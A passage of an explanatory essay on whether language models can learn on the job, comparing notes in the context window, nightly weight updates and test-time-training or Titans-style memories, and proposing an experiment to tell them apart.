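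A language model has a rough counterpart to each system. Pretraining changes the weights slowly on thoroughly mixed text, and the context window takes in new facts immediately. The model lacks the transfer from the context window to the weights. Developers do something similar when they train the next model, but they do it months apart and for all users together, so one person's corrections may never reach the new model.

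### Notes, long inputs or new weights

Some people think learning after training is the main ability that language models lack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that models don't improve on the job as an employee does, and that notes can't make up for it. He compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each new student read instructions based on the last one's mistakes. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the AI company Pathway, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are badly suited to learning from experience. Her company sells an alternative, a model called BDH with 150 million parameters, so she has an interest in that conclusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that learning inside a long enough context may provide most of this ability.

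For facts, the evidence favours notes over changes to the weights. The language models that Balesni and colleagues trained on new facts couldn't link two of them without writing out the steps, and Berglund and colleagues' models couldn't infer "B is A" after training on "A is B". Models do both much more reliably when the facts are in the prompt. Writing a correction into the weights can therefore leave a model with knowledge that it can use in only one direction, whereas it can use a line in its notes in both. Notes are less clearly suited to skills, because written advice isn't enough to learn something like the saxophone, and a model that relies on notes has to process them again for every task.

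A few designs do change part of the network during use. In the test-time training layers of Yu Sun and colleagues, the memory is itself a small model, which takes a learning step on every token it reads. If that small model is a matrix $S$ that should return the value $v$ for the key $k$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\beta$ gives

$$S_{\text{new}} = S - \beta\,(Sk - v)\,k^{\top} = S\,(I - \beta kk^{\top}) + \beta\, v k^{\top}$$

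Apart from the decay factor and the scaling of the last term, this is the Gated DeltaNet update. Keeping a state and learning can therefore use the same arithmetic and differ in how long the result lasts. Sun and colleagues' models, which had 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, matched or beat a transformer and Mamba at predicting text. Mamba stopped benefiting from additional text after about 16,000 tokens, while the models with the new layers continued to benefit.

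Titans, a Google design from the end of 2024, also updates a small network as it reads, and changes it more when the text is surprising. In its developers' tests, it did better than several other recurrent designs at finding facts in long inputs. Nested Learning, a later Google proposal, has different parts of a network learn at different speeds, which is closer to the division between hippocampus and cortex.

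Sun and colleagues' layers and Titans start every new text from the same initial memory, so these tests concern long inputs and don't show learning from one day to the next. The design would let a developer save the memory, which takes about one megabyte per recurrent layer in the Olmo hybrid. Developers decide whether to keep it or continue training the weights, and there are good reasons for caution. One set of weights serves millions of people, so what one user teaches it could leak to another, and safety tests apply only to the weights the testers examined.

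A fair trial would give several copies of one model the same job for some weeks. One copy would keep notes, one would train every night on the day's corrections mixed with older examples, and one would save a recurrent memory. If only the copy with notes failed to improve steadily, the frozen weights would be the cause. If nightly training improved performance on the job but damaged other skills, the training method would still need work. There would be a strong case that the transformer's design limits learning on the job only if the saved memory succeeded where the other two methods failed.
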